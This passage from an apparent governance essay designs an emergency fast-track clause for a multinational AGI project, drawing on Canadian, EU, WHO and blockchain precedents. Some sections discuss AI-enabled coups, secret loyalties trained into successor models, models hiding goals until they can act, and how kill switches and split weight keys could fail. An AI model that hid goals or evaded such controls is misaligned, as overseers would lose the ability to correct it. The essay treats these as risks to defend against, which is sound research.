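| House of Commons | 21 February 2022 | Confirmed the emergency by 185 votes to 151 |
| Senate | February 2022 | Was still debating when the emergency ended, and never voted |
| Public Order Emergency Commission | Early 2023 | Found that the government had met the legal standard |
| Federal Court | January 2024 | Found that no national emergency justified using the Act |
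| Federal Court of Appeal | January 2026 | Upheld that ruling unanimously |
| Supreme Court | 22 October 2026 | Agreed to hear the government's appeal |

The Commons voted after the police had cleared the streets, so its members were judging an operation that had already succeeded. They divided mostly by party. Trudeau's Liberals lacked a majority and needed the New Democrats' votes, so approval was not automatic, but the vote probably did not measure whether the legal conditions had been met. The courts addressed that question directly, and the appeal judges found that the protests, however disruptive, "fell well short of a threat to national security".

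CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the government accuses the judges of a different kind of unfairness, "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight". The objection has some force. Richard Mosley, the Federal Court judge, wrote that he might have agreed with the decision had he been at the cabinet table. Critics of Gross worry that success makes reviewers too lenient, but it can also make them too harsh, because a danger that has passed looks smaller than it did at the time. Reviewers could reduce both errors by judging the decision only on what the government knew when it acted, which requires a record made before the outcome was known.

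The Commons also took only a week to complete its review, while the Federal Court took nearly two years. Canada's Supreme Court will probably rule more than five years after the emergency, which lasted nine days. A late ruling can still make the next government more careful, and Canada lost little by waiting because the emergency had already ended. But if an AGI project waited two years for a ruling, the holder of the emergency powers might no longer have to obey it.

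## Crisis overrides in bodies with many veto holders

All of Canada's reviewers belonged to one state, whose police and banks generally carry out its institutions' decisions. A joint AGI project would have no police of its own. Its members would share control, carry out most decisions themselves and be able to leave, as Britain left the EU in 2020 and the US left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026. A member that stayed could still obstruct the others by withholding money or blocking unrelated business. International organisations have the same problem, and so do blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers maintained by many independent operators. Both resemble a joint project more closely in this respect than Rome or Weimar Germany does, and some have found ways to act in a crisis without everyone's consent.

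### Article 122 and the frozen Russian assets

EU members make most foreign policy decisions unanimously. After the EU froze the Russian central bank's assets in 2022, all 27 members had to agree every six months to renew the freeze, so any one of them could end it by refusing. Hungary had threatened to refuse. The assets were worth about €210 billion, and most were at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium.

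Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council, where the member governments vote, adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation" without every government's consent. It applies particularly when supplies of something like energy run short. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must propose the measure. The Council then decides by qualified majority, which requires 55% of the members, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Fifteen governments can be enough to pass a measure, and at least four are needed to block one. The European Parliament, which makes most EU laws jointly with the Council, has no vote.

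On 12 December 2025 the Council used Article 122 to ban any transfer of the assets to Russia. Twenty-five members voted in favour and two against, according to LaPresse's *Ukraine, EU countries give green light to indefinite freeze on Russian assets* (2025). The two were Hungary and Slovakia. Kreilinger notes in *Article 122 TFEU* (2025) that the process took nine days from the Commission's proposal.

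The Council also changed what happens if nobody acts.

| | Under the sanctions rules | Under Article 122 |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The freeze ends within six months | The freeze continues |
| To continue the freeze | All 27 members must agree | No vote is necessary |
| To end the freeze | One member can refuse to renew it | The Commission must propose it and a qualified majority must agree |

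The measure, *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the EU, 2025), describes the ban as temporary but sets no end date. The ban is to end once Russia has stopped the war, has paid Ukraine enough reparations for reconstruction, and has "objectively ceased to pose a serious risk" of severe difficulties to the EU's economy. The regulation gives no independent body the job of judging whether these conditions have been met. The Commission must review the ban every year, starting by 31 December 2026, but its review cannot end the ban. Four member states with more than 35% of the EU's population could keep the ban in force indefinitely, and the Commission could do the same by not proposing to end it.

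The old rule was also dangerous, since one government's veto could have released €210 billion to Russia while it was at war with Ukraine. But the Council could have removed the veto and kept an expiry date, for example by requiring a qualified majority to renew the freeze each year. It seems to have wanted to avoid renewals altogether. A senior diplomat told Euronews (2025) that the aim was "not to roll over the immobilisation every six months". The drafters of a fast-track clause could easily make the same choice without noticing, because suspending the veto and abolishing renewal both solve the immediate problem.

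### Calling foreign policy economic policy

Article 122 is about the economy, and freezing a foreign state's assets is normally foreign policy. The Council connected the two by arguing that Russia would use the money to prolong the war and carry out sabotage and cyberattacks in Europe, which would damage the EU's economy.

In Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), the legal scholars Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp argue that this breaks the EU treaties. The EU's courts choose a measure's legal basis by its main purpose, and another treaty article protects the foreign policy procedure from encroachment. The new ban is worded almost identically to the old sanction, so Leichsenring and Popp find it hard to see why the same freeze should be meant mainly to punish Russia in one law and mainly to protect the European economy in the other. A reader, Bruno Striebel, replied that the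 courts have not interpreted the protective article in its current form and have let the EU pursue foreign policy aims under other parts of the treaties. Leichsenring accepted that the courts had not settled the point, but answered that they had never allowed this where foreign policy was the main purpose.

Leichsenring and Popp make the stronger argument about the ban's purpose, since the Commission proposed it as part of a plan to finance Ukraine. They also consider the Council's decision politically understandable, because Hungary and Slovakia had left the other members no realistic alternative.

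President Ebert had similarly used a clause about public safety to deal with Germany's currency. If a fast-track clause covered the security of an AGI project but not the deployment of new models, supporters of a deployment could describe it as a security measure, and might believe it.

Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta voted for the ban but reportedly added a statement that it should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. Three days later Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, suggested using Article 122 again, this time to lend the frozen money to Ukraine. EU leaders chose a different loan, perhaps partly because of the statement, but nothing obliged Merz to respect it.

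The EU has used Article 122 more often since 2022. Kreilinger counts five regulations under the article in the twelve years before 2022, six in 2022 and 2023, and two in 2025. Europe had more crises in the later years, so the increase does not prove that governments became less scrupulous. The change in duration is stronger evidence. Leichsenring points out that the earlier Article 122 measures responding to the war in Ukraine all had time limits, unlike the asset freeze.

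### The defence loans and the courts

The other regulation of 2025 created Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which offers EU members €150 billion in loans to buy military equipment. This time the main objection came from the European Parliament, which supported the loans but had no vote on them. Its legal affairs committee voted 20 to 0, with three abstentions, to back a lawsuit, according to Eunews (2025).

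Parliament sued in August 2025. *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (Council of the EU, 2025), a note by the Council's lawyers, summarises Parliament's two arguments. Parliament says that SAFE is industrial policy, which falls under a different treaty article that gives Parliament a say, and that the Council did not adequately explain why it chose Article 122. The Commission maintains that Article 122 was the only appropriate basis. The case was still pending in April 2026, when Finabel, an organisation of European armies, published Chieze's *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE* (2026). Chieze calls the case a test of the EU's "emergency constitution" and expects the Court to uphold the loans.

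SAFE lending has continued while the case is pending, and Parliament itself asked the Court to keep SAFE in force until it rules. Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission approved a €5.4 billion loan to Hungary and completed the first round, leaving just over €21 billion. Nearly €129 billion of the total was therefore already allocated. A ruling for Parliament could restrain the next use of Article 122, but it would be very hard to reverse arms purchases already made with the loans.

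Hungary, then still under Viktor Orbán, and the Russian central bank have each asked the EU's courts to annul the asset freeze (Austrian Parliament, *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26* (2026)). The bank argues, among other things, that adopting the freeze by majority vote was a serious procedural violation (The Moscow Times, *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU's Indefinite Asset Freeze in European Court* (2026)). Such cases usually take well over a year, so the first annual review will probably come before a judgment. Kreilinger thinks a court that annulled the regulation would probably still keep its effects in place.

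In an earlier lawsuit, Hungary challenged the EU's decision to use the interest from the frozen Russian assets to buy weapons for Ukraine through a separate fund. The other members had excluded Hungary from the vote because they did not count it as a contributor. In September 2026, the General Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the exclusion was lawful, since it has almost no power to review foreign policy, according to Hromadske's *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset proceeds for Ukraine*.

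A member that dislikes an EU foreign policy decision can generally veto it but has little access to the courts, while under Article 122 it can sue but has no veto. In the dispute over the interest, Hungary could do neither. An AGI project that suspended a member's veto would need to give it another way to object, as Article 122 does. Hungary's exclusion also shows that a member's rights can depend on how the rules define a contributor.

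### What outvoted members can still do

The EU had already learned in 2015 that passing a decision does not ensure that members carry it out. During the refugee crisis, the Council used a different emergency article to share out 120,000 asylum seekers among the members, outvoting Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Hungary took in none of its share. The EU's highest court ruled against Hungary, Poland and Czechia in 2020, more than two years after the scheme had ended. Under this scheme and an earlier one for 40,000 people, EU countries relocated only about 35,000 people in total.

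The asset freeze had much better prospects because it did not need Hungary's help. Most of the money was in Belgium, which voted for it. An override is therefore likely to work when the members who voted for it can carry it out themselves. Under Intelsat for AGI, the US could deploy a model from data centres on its own territory even if the other founders objected. But the project would depend on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for its chips, so outvoting them on chip exports might achieve as little as outvoting Hungary on refugees did.

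Outvoted members can also retaliate on other decisions. Kreilinger warned that Hungary might veto everything that still required unanimity, including other sanctions on Russia, and that this could paralyse the EU. Other members could try to suspend Hungary's voting rights, but a single ally could prevent that. The danger is greatest when a fast-track clause suspends only some vetoes, which most drafters would want for good reasons.

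A majority can sometimes get objectors to stand aside by exempting them from the cost. In December 2025, EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion and spared Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia any share of the cost. This would be harder in an AGI project, because a country that opted out of the cost would still be exposed to the effects of a dangerous model.

### Why some international emergency powers last

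In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen studied what happens to these powers after a crisis, using six cases from the UN Security Council, the WHO and the EU. In some cases the power became a normal part of the organisation's authority, and in others a backlash reversed or contained it.

Kreuder-Sonnen explains the difference by who could argue more convincingly about proportionality (roughly, whether the power suited the danger and was no greater than necessary). The power tended to last if its defenders could justify it in those terms, and to shrink if its critics could show that it was excessive. He concludes that this explanation fits all six cases better than those based on the organisation's design or on the balance of power among its members. Six cases are not many for choosing between three explanations, particularly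 when the strongest states may also find it easiest to get their arguments heard.

The WHO's record fits his account fairly well. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, it advised travellers to avoid places such as Toronto and Hong Kong, without clear authority or the consent of the governments concerned. The outbreak ended within months. Two years later, the members rewrote their health treaty so that the WHO's director-general could declare an international emergency even if the affected country objected. In 2009 the director-general used this power for swine flu, which turned out milder than many had feared. Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger and hiding its advisers' names. The WHO now publishes those names, but the director-general can still declare an emergency over the affected country's objection.

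The WHO's members judged both of its responses with hindsight. The organization gained authority after a disease that was contained and lost some trust after one that was mild.

The Security Council's blacklist of suspected terrorists shows that critics may need more than a good argument. After September 2001 the Council greatly expanded the list, and every state had to freeze the assets of the people on it. Those people had no hearing, and a name could be removed only if all fifteen Council members agreed. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the EU's measures against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had been unable to defend himself. European governments then had to choose between obeying the Security Council and obeying their own court.

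The Council created an independent ombudsperson the following year to examine requests for removal. In 2011 it reversed the default for the al-Qaida list, where removing a name had required every member's consent. If the ombudsperson now recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Kreuder-Sonnen's emphasis on argument is plausible here, since the complaint about fair hearings was hard to answer. But governments had heard it for years, and they made their largest concessions after a court whose cooperation they needed had accepted it.

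### Emergency stops on blockchains

Blockchains have had hundreds of emergencies, while international organisations have had too few for useful statistics. Programs on a blockchain can hold very large sums, and normally no single person can reverse a transaction or change the rules. If a thief finds a flaw in a program, all the money may be gone before everybody agrees on a response, so many systems give somebody the power to pause a program or freeze an account.

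*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) collects 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. An emergency power could in principle have helped in 601 of them, and somebody used one in 130. For 52 of these interventions, Elem and Talmon could verify who had acted, how quickly and with what result.

| Who intervened | Verified cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Average success |
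|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed group of key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| A delegated council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A vote of the whole community | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The voting figure is weak evidence that votes work best and that speed hardly matters, because it averages only five scores (100%, 100%, 100%, 73% and 66%). One more vote that failed completely would reduce it to 73%. The five cases also differ too much to average. One was a change of settings when a digital currency lost its peg to the dollar, and another was a blocklist that operators enforced after the community had authorised it.

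In two of the others, somebody had frozen the money before the vote. Thieves took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, in May 2025. Sui's operators quickly froze $162 million of it by refusing to process the thieves' transactions, and a later vote authorised them to return it. The frozen share, about 74%, is almost exactly the vote's success score, although the freeze saved the money and the vote only decided what to do with it.

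In the oldest case, the 2016 theft from a fund called the DAO, the fund's rules kept the thief from withdrawing the money for several weeks, and the Ethereum community used the time to agree on rewriting the ledger. Communities are more likely to vote when there is still something to save, so the cases with votes exclude many hopeless ones. Elem and Talmon say that the 87.8% reflects recovery and legitimacy more than the ability to stop an attack.

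Some users rejected the vote on the DAO and continued the original ledger, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. Leaving is easy when every member has a complete copy of the system. Dividing an AI model's weights among the founders, as Intelsat for AGI proposes, would stop a dissatisfied member from doing the same.

The difference between councils and key holders is also weak evidence, because only nine cases involved councils and the two groups may have faced different attacks. Some attacks are over within a single transaction, so even half an hour is far too slow to stop them. Still, the data suggest that a council need not be much slower than a few key holders, and that narrow powers are no less effective than broad ones. Interventions aimed at particular accounts or functions had an average success of 43.5%, compared with 40.4% for those that stopped a whole program or network, and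 were slightly faster.

A narrow power can still fail to achieve its purpose. After an attack in November 2025, Sonic Labs froze the suspected thief's accounts within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but it didn't block permissions that let another account move the money, and 78.5% of it was lost.

### A formula for the cost of an emergency power

To compare designs, Elem and Talmon add up what each is expected to cost:

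ExpectedCost(*m*) = CentralizationCost(*m*) + Σ Pr[*h*] × (Time(*m*) × DamageRate(*h*) + BlastRate(*m*))

Here *m* is a design for the emergency power, such as a council that can pause one program, and *h* is a type of incident. The symbol Σ means adding up the result for every type of incident. The other terms are:

- CentralizationCost(*m*) is the cost of having the power at all, even if nobody uses it, because people trust the system less.
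- Pr[*h*] is the probability that an incident of type *h* happens in the period under consideration.
- Time(*m*) is how long the design takes to contain an incident.
- DamageRate(*h*) is how much the incident costs for each unit of time until then.
- BlastRate(*m*) is the harm that the intervention does to bystanders. Despite its name, it is a single cost and does not grow with time.

The sum should leave out the possibility that nothing happens, or the formula will charge for interventions that never take place.

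Suppose there is a 10% chance this year of a theft that drains $10 million an hour. If stopping it takes a week-long vote, the expected loss is 0.1 × 168 hours × $10 million per hour, or $168 million. A council that takes 75 minutes reduces this to $1.25 million, and key holders who take 30 minutes reduce it to $0.5 million. Replacing the vote with a council saves nearly $167 million, while replacing the council with key holders saves only another $750,000. The money would probably run out before the week ended, but even if the theft stopped after ten hours, switching from the vote to a council would save $8.75 million, still far more than switching from the council to key holders. Key holders would be the better choice only if the council was hardly any safer from abuse.

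This is the formula's most useful lesson for an AGI project, although its standing cost is very hard to measure. Elem and Talmon estimate that cost by multiplying a system's market value by a discount for centralisation, then reducing it if people sound positive about emergency powers in online discussions. The average sentiment in the 271 posts they analysed was almost neutral. That is evidence of people's opinions, but not of whether those opinions change a system's value. If one member could use an emergency to take permanent control of AGI, the other members' enthusiasm for the clause would not reduce the harm. Elem and Talmon accept that such terms are more useful as aids to thinking than as quantities to calculate.

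The formula also assumes that the chance of an incident is the same for every design, so it can't account for Justice Jackson's worry that emergency powers kindle emergencies. On blockchains, attackers can target the emergency power itself. In October 2024, for example, thieves took about $50 million from the lender Radiant Capital by compromising the devices that held its developers' keys. Radiant's council paused the system in just under two hours and removed the compromised key holders that evening.

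### Balancer's expired pause powers

Balancer, a trading system on several blockchains, shows what can go wrong when software enforces the expiry of an emergency power. Its designers let a team pause each new pool of money in an emergency, but the software removed this power a fixed period after the pool was created. This reassured users that the team's power to interfere with their money was temporary.

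In November 2025 thieves exploited a rounding error in some of these pools. In the newer pools the pause power was still active, so when a monitoring service detected the attack, the team stopped it. In the older pools the power had expired, and the team could do nothing, even if many users wanted it to. The thieves took about $95 million in all. The comparison is unusually clean because the same attack hit similar pools with and without an emergency power.

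Sunset clauses in national constitutions usually end a particular emergency, and the government can declare another if a new danger appears. Balancer's sunset clause ended the ability to respond to any future emergency. An AGI project could put a short limit on each use of a fast-track clause and keep the clause itself. Setting a fixed date to abolish the clause would be risky while the project's models were still becoming more capable.

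Elem and Talmon recommend that councils periodically seek a new mandate and that a pause power expire only after the system has passed specific tests, such as a mathematical proof that its code is correct or a long period in which outsiders paid to search for flaws find no serious ones. Outsiders can check whether a system has passed such tests more easily than they can check whether Russia has "objectively" stopped threatening Europe's economy. But no comparable test yet exists for an advanced AI model, and if the members chose a condition the model could never meet, the pause power would be permanent in practice.

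StakeWise, another blockchain system, lost money in the same attack. A group of seven, only one of them from the team that built StakeWise, used an emergency power to recover $20.7 million from the thieves. The team then asked users to vote on giving up that power. If users agree and thieves later find another flaw, StakeWise will be as defenceless as Balancer's older pools.

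## Designing a fast-track clause for a joint AGI project

No joint AGI project exists, so nobody has used a fast-track clause in one. StakeWise's users can study what the thieves took from Balancer before they vote, but the founders of an AGI project could draw only on published proposals, general reasoning about AI, and the record of states and organisations that never controlled anything like AGI.

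### What published proposals say about emergencies

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a United Nations body that would ban unauthorised AGI development and coordinate authorised development. Christoph wrote the proposal for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The body's Executive Council would normally decide by consensus. In an emergency, the chair and at least two deputies could agree to shut down dangerous systems, restrict access to computing worldwide, impose software patches and coordinate an international response. The full Council would review their action within 48 hours.

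Christoph also describes a second procedure, in which two-thirds of the "available" Council members can pass emergency measures, subject to review by the full Council within seven days. It is unclear how the two procedures fit together. Neither has an end date or a rule for what happens to a measure if the review never takes place. The word "available" also creates a risk. If only nine members of a 15-member council could be reached, six could act for the whole council, and somebody might arrange for the six absent members to be out of reach. Hitler's ministers planned to pass the Enabling Act in much the same way.

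*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone, so there are no foreign vetoes to suspend, but its rules for pausing are more detailed. Any member of the technical staff who suspects imminent danger can halt a training run through one designated contact, who must avoid interacting with the model in case it has learned to manipulate people. Staff then have to justify the halt to two oversight teams within about an hour, and longer halts need approval from increasingly senior people. If the concern remains, resuming requires a supermajority vote by a board of technical experts.

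Most emergency powers make it easier to act, whereas these rules make it easy to stop work and hard to restart it. Hastings-Woodhouse compares them to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. A saboteur could also stop work, but would need senior support to stop it for long.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also keep the people who track rival countries' progress separate from the people building AGI, because the builders might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify moving faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own work less cautious.

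Both proposals mainly cover halts. The members of Intelsat for AGI might also want to deploy a stronger model in a crisis or cut off a rival's trade, and those powers need stricter rules. A mistaken halt usually causes a delay, while a mistaken deployment may be impossible to reverse. A halt can still do harm, for example if a member orders one in everybody else's data centres on security grounds and leaves its own running.

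### How an AGI project differs from a state

When a state of emergency ends, the police lose their power to search homes without a warrant, and the searches mostly stop. In an AGI project, the effects of emergency actions could outlast the emergency. Once somebody has decrypted a model's weights, anyone with access can copy them, and the copies will still run after the authority to use them has expired. A finished training run is just as permanent, because the new model exists and its developers know how to make another. A sunset clause therefore protects the members only against actions that stop when the authority expires. They need to prohibit actions with lasting effects or leave them to the ordinary vote.

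Rulers have also depended on people who could refuse to obey. In South Korea, some of the soldiers sent to the National Assembly hesitated. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this restraint by replacing soldiers, officials and workers with systems loyal to one person. It also describes how a leader could have AI systems build secret loyalties into the next generation of models, which would then pass them on to their successors. Researchers have already built experimental models that conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it.

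These risks depend on AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design and cyberattacks, and on institutions choosing to rely on it. Forethought also expects public pressure for AI systems to obey the law before they obey their leaders. A system that reliably refused unlawful orders could be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. As a step in this direction, the draft treaty in Intelsat for AGI suggests rules to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. The safeguard would depend on who could retrain the system during an emergency.

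The third difference is that a short lead might become permanent. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading developer uses its AI to automate research and extends its lead. They warn that power could build up this way inside a developer without anyone outside noticing. A national government that overstays an emergency by three months can still lose the next election, but there might be no later chance to remove whoever holds emergency powers in an AGI project.

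*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If events in the twentieth century had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within a day would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Rapid progress strengthens the case for a fast-track clause, but it also makes decisions under the clause less trustworthy. More would also change before any deadline, since a 30-day emergency would contain about ten months of progress at the old rate.

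None of this is certain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* acknowledges that bottlenecks could slow AI progress and let competitors catch up soon. If that happened, capture would be more like the kinds that states have survived. But the founders would have to write their clause before they knew which kind of capture they faced.

### A draft clause for nine founders

The draft below gives the emergency powers to the US, because half of the project's computing would be on US territory, where nobody else could easily carry out orders against its wishes. But only the other eight founders can declare an emergency.

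| Term | Draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | Any founder can halt a training run or deployment for 48 hours, and any four can extend the halt | Hastings-Woodhouse makes stopping easy, and four founders can already block a deployment |
| Declarer | Four of the eight founders other than the US, after a report from a monitoring office that is separate from the developers | In 2020, governments that stood to gain more power were more likely to declare an emergency |
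| Holder | The US, through the project's director | Roman consuls could not name themselves dictator |
| Listed powers | Isolate data centres and secure model weights; use a finished, tested model inside the project for defence; suspend AI-related trade with a named country | Narrow interventions on blockchains worked about as well as broad ones |
| Excluded powers | Amend the treaty; change votes or members' standing; alter whom the AI obeys; start or continue a training run without ordinary approval; release weights; disable kill switches or inspections | Hindenburg dissolved the body that could annul his decrees, and Hitler's ministers planned to exclude hostile deputies |
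| Lapse | After 14 days, unless renewed; any five founders can end it sooner | American emergencies last for decades when ending them takes a two-thirds vote |
| Renewal | For 14 days at a time, by six founders at first and seven after that, with one vote each; new grounds count as a renewal | Ackerman's rising threshold, and Hungary's switch from the pandemic to the war in Ukraine |
| Review | The other eight founders vote on each measure within 30 days, and it lapses without the support of five; auditors then inspect every model involved | Governor Eyre of Jamaica approved his own indemnity |

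Fourteen days is about 15% of the 93-day lead Raschka calculated for the best proprietary models. Founders could vote from their capitals, so the holder could not end an emergency vote by closing a building. The auditors would judge each measure on a record the director had to write before knowing the outcome, because hindsight seems to have influenced Canada's reviewers.

The draft also replaces the two-thirds test of vote share with a simple majority. Under the two-thirds test, the US and four equal-sized allies would fall half a percentage point short once other countries had bought all the equity on sale. The next table shows how many of the smaller founders must support the US at each stage.

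| Stage | Smaller founders who must join the US | Smaller founders who can block | Can the US block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary major decision | 5 of 8 | 4 | Yes |
| First 14 days of an emergency | 4 of 8 | 5 | Yes |
| Next 14 days | 5 of 8 | 4 | Yes |
| Each later 14 days | 6 of 8 | 3 | Yes |

In the first two weeks, four smaller founders can no longer block the response. The US keeps its veto throughout, because it can refuse to use the emergency powers and because no proposal can get a majority of vote share without its support. The smaller founders could use the clause to halt activities such as a reckless American training run, but not to make the US deploy a defence or impose sanctions, even if the US had caused the crisis.

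The clause also saves less time than its name suggests, because it lowers the requirement by only one vote, from six of the nine founders for an ordinary decision to five for an emergency. Lowering it further would let a minority of the founders suspend the rights of the majority. Most of the time saved would come from voting once on the emergency instead of separately on each measure, which might take weeks to negotiate.

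Giving the fast-track power to a small council would be safer than giving it to the US alone, and on blockchains councils were not much slower than individual key holders. Suppose the council consisted of the US and two of the eight smaller founders, chosen by lot, and the US needed the support of at least one of them. If four of the eight opposed action, there would be a 21% chance that both seats went to opponents, who could then block it again. The smaller founders might accept that risk in exchange for requiring a second founder to approve every order, but the US probably would not.

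The power to use a finished model inside the project needs particular care because, according to Stix and colleagues, a developer could build up power unseen through internal use. The holder should therefore be able to use the model only for stated defensive tasks, such as finding and repairing flaws in the members' computer systems, and never to help design new AI. Inspectors from at least two other founders would need to see the logs as the work happened.

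Christoph's emergency patches would also need a limit. A patch to the software around a model is easy to remove, but retraining the model to fix a fault could hide a new loyalty in it. The draft therefore forbids retraining in an emergency, even though some faults can only be repaired that way. The project could switch the faulty model off until six founders agreed on a repair.

The ban on new training runs will be the hardest exclusion to defend if a rival is about to overtake the project, because the US might argue that the project must be allowed to build a defensive model. But a training run probably takes longer than a vote, and it creates a lasting advantage that an expiry date can't remove. If the US can't persuade five of its eight closest partners that the danger justifies a new run, they may have good reasons for refusing.

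### Whether keys and kill switches could enforce the end date

The US might ignore the end date. Intelsat for AGI includes two safeguards against a US takeover: weights that only two-thirds of the founders, acting together, can decrypt, and data-centre kill switches that every founder's leaders can use. Forethought proposes dividing the weights only "if technically feasible". Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a key into nine pieces so that any six will rebuild it and any five reveal nothing, but the difficulty comes after the founders use the key to decrypt the weights.

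A lock that needs six pieces to open would defeat part of the draft clause. The US and four allies could lawfully order a finished model into use but could not decrypt it with their five pieces. Lowering the requirement to five would let any five founders decrypt any model, even without an emergency. It would be better to give the monitoring office a tenth piece, which it would release only after a valid declaration. Five founders and the office could then decrypt the model together, but the office could not decrypt it alone. However, this would give thieves and governments a reason to pressure the office.

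Divided keys can prevent an emergency deployment from starting. Once the model is running, however, its weights are already decrypted on the host's machines, so the founders cannot stop it by taking back their pieces of the key.

Chips that work only with a current licence could do more. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a proposal for them from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. If each licence lasted 14 days and six founders had to sign the next one, the model would stop when the emergency lapsed, unless they agreed to continue. This sunset clause would take effect without anyone's cooperation and, unlike Balancer's, would leave the project able to respond to later crises. RAND's researchers thought that such chips were possible in principle but might take several years to develop and deploy. A government with physical control of the chips could also try to alter them, or copy the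 weights to chips that needed no licence.

Kill switches conflict with the project's aim of protecting the model weights. Hastings-Woodhouse would protect them by disconnecting the data centres from outside networks, and points out that this rules out a remote shutdown device. Even the US president would have to order someone on site to use the switch. If the Dutch prime minister wanted to shut down a data centre in Texas, a Dutch official inside it would have to use the switch, and American guards could stop the official.

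Engineers could perhaps add a narrow one-way connection that carries a regular signal into the building, and set the machines to stop if the signal fails. Cutting the connection would then stop the machines too. But the host could still rebuild the equipment, given time, and a rival who learned how to interrupt the signal could shut the project down when the members needed it.

The plan would also let American leaders use the switches in other countries. A captor that had disabled the switches at home could then turn off the half of the project's computing that was abroad and keep the only working half. Each founder should therefore be able to protect its own data centres from a shutdown ordered by a member that has broken the treaty, although members might disagree about who had broken it.

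These safeguards would probably delay capture more than prevent it, and a delay helps only if the other founders can use it. They could stop supplying chips and chip-making machines, but chips already installed would keep working. The non-American half of the computing is a stronger protection, as long as it can run the same models and its hosts can keep it running without American help. The founders should test both conditions before a crisis. Christoph proposes a simulated emergency for the UN body. An annual rehearsal in which the US actually gave up its temporary access would also show every member how that access normally ends.

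### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation can show what the founders would have to believe for a fast-track clause to be worthwhile. It compares the disasters that speed would prevent with the extra risk of capture:

*q* = *p* × (*a* − *b*) × *L* / *C*

- *q* is the most extra risk of capture the founders should accept over the project's lifetime.
- *p* is the chance that the project meets a crisis too fast for its ordinary rules.
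- *a* is the chance that quick action in such a crisis prevents a disaster.
- *b* is the chance that haste causes a disaster that the vetoes would have prevented.
- *L* is the harm from a disaster, and *C* is the harm from capture.

The numbers in the following table are invented. In every row, the chance of a fast crisis is 10%, and quick action has a 20% chance of preventing a disaster.

| Invented case | Chance that haste causes a disaster | Harm from capture, compared with a disaster | Break-even extra risk of capture |
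|---|---|---|---|
| Haste is harmless | 0% | Equal | 2% |
| Haste is dangerous | 15% | Equal | 0.5% |
| Capture is much worse | 0% | Five times as great | 0.4% |
| Both | 15% | Five times as great | 0.1% |

The answer varies twentyfold between the first and last rows, and reasonable people could hold either set of beliefs. Nobody could estimate the risk of capture to within a tenth of a percentage point, so the founders can't use the calculation to decide whether to adopt a clause. But it shows that the danger of haste matters as much as the benefit of speed, although supporters of fast-track clauses may be tempted to count only the benefit.

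False alarms also count against the clause, because each one gives the holder emergency powers. If the break-even risk is 2% and the founders declare four emergencies during the project's life, each can add only about 0.5 percentage points of risk. If the clause encouraged emergencies, as Justice Jackson feared emergency powers would, it would use up the 2% without preventing any more disasters.

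On the other hand, only the capture risk that the clause adds counts against it. Suppose that in a fast crisis there is a 5% chance that the US will seize control unlawfully without the clause, and a 2% chance with it, because the US would have a lawful way to act. If the chance of such a crisis is 10%, the clause removes 0.3 percentage points of risk, which illustrates Machiavelli's argument. Under the assumptions in the last row, this reduction would be worth three times as much as the net benefit of acting quickly, which is equivalent to only 0.1 percentage points of capture risk.

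The method is more useful for comparing two drafts. Suppose the powers in the draft above would prevent a disaster in 15% of fast crises, and adding emergency training runs would raise this to 20%. If the harms are equal and haste is harmless, the added power is worth having only if it raises the risk of capture by less than 0.5 percentage points. I expect most of the founders would doubt that the increase is that small, since training a new model gives the holder its best opportunity to build in a hidden loyalty.

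### The cases for no clause and for a broad one

The founders could leave out the fast-track clause. The draft saves only one vote, and in a real emergency six of nine close allies might agree quickly, as most of the Reichstag's parties did in 1923. They could also speed up their ordinary procedure by keeping delegates permanently on call and requiring a vote within 24 hours.

The founders could also consent to emergency responses in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends detailed plans for events such as the theft of model weights, a rival's achievement of AGI, or an attempted coup inside the project. The founders could approve each plan as a major decision, with every veto in force. If thieves then stole a model, the director could carry out the agreed response at once. No member would lose its veto, because each could have blocked the plan before it was approved.

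Advance consent is the best alternative to a fast-track clause, but it covers only crises that the founders foresee. Someone must also decide whether a plan's conditions have been met, and that person becomes the one who declares the emergency. Judging by Bjørnskov and Voigt's data, omitting a clause does not seem to prevent emergencies.

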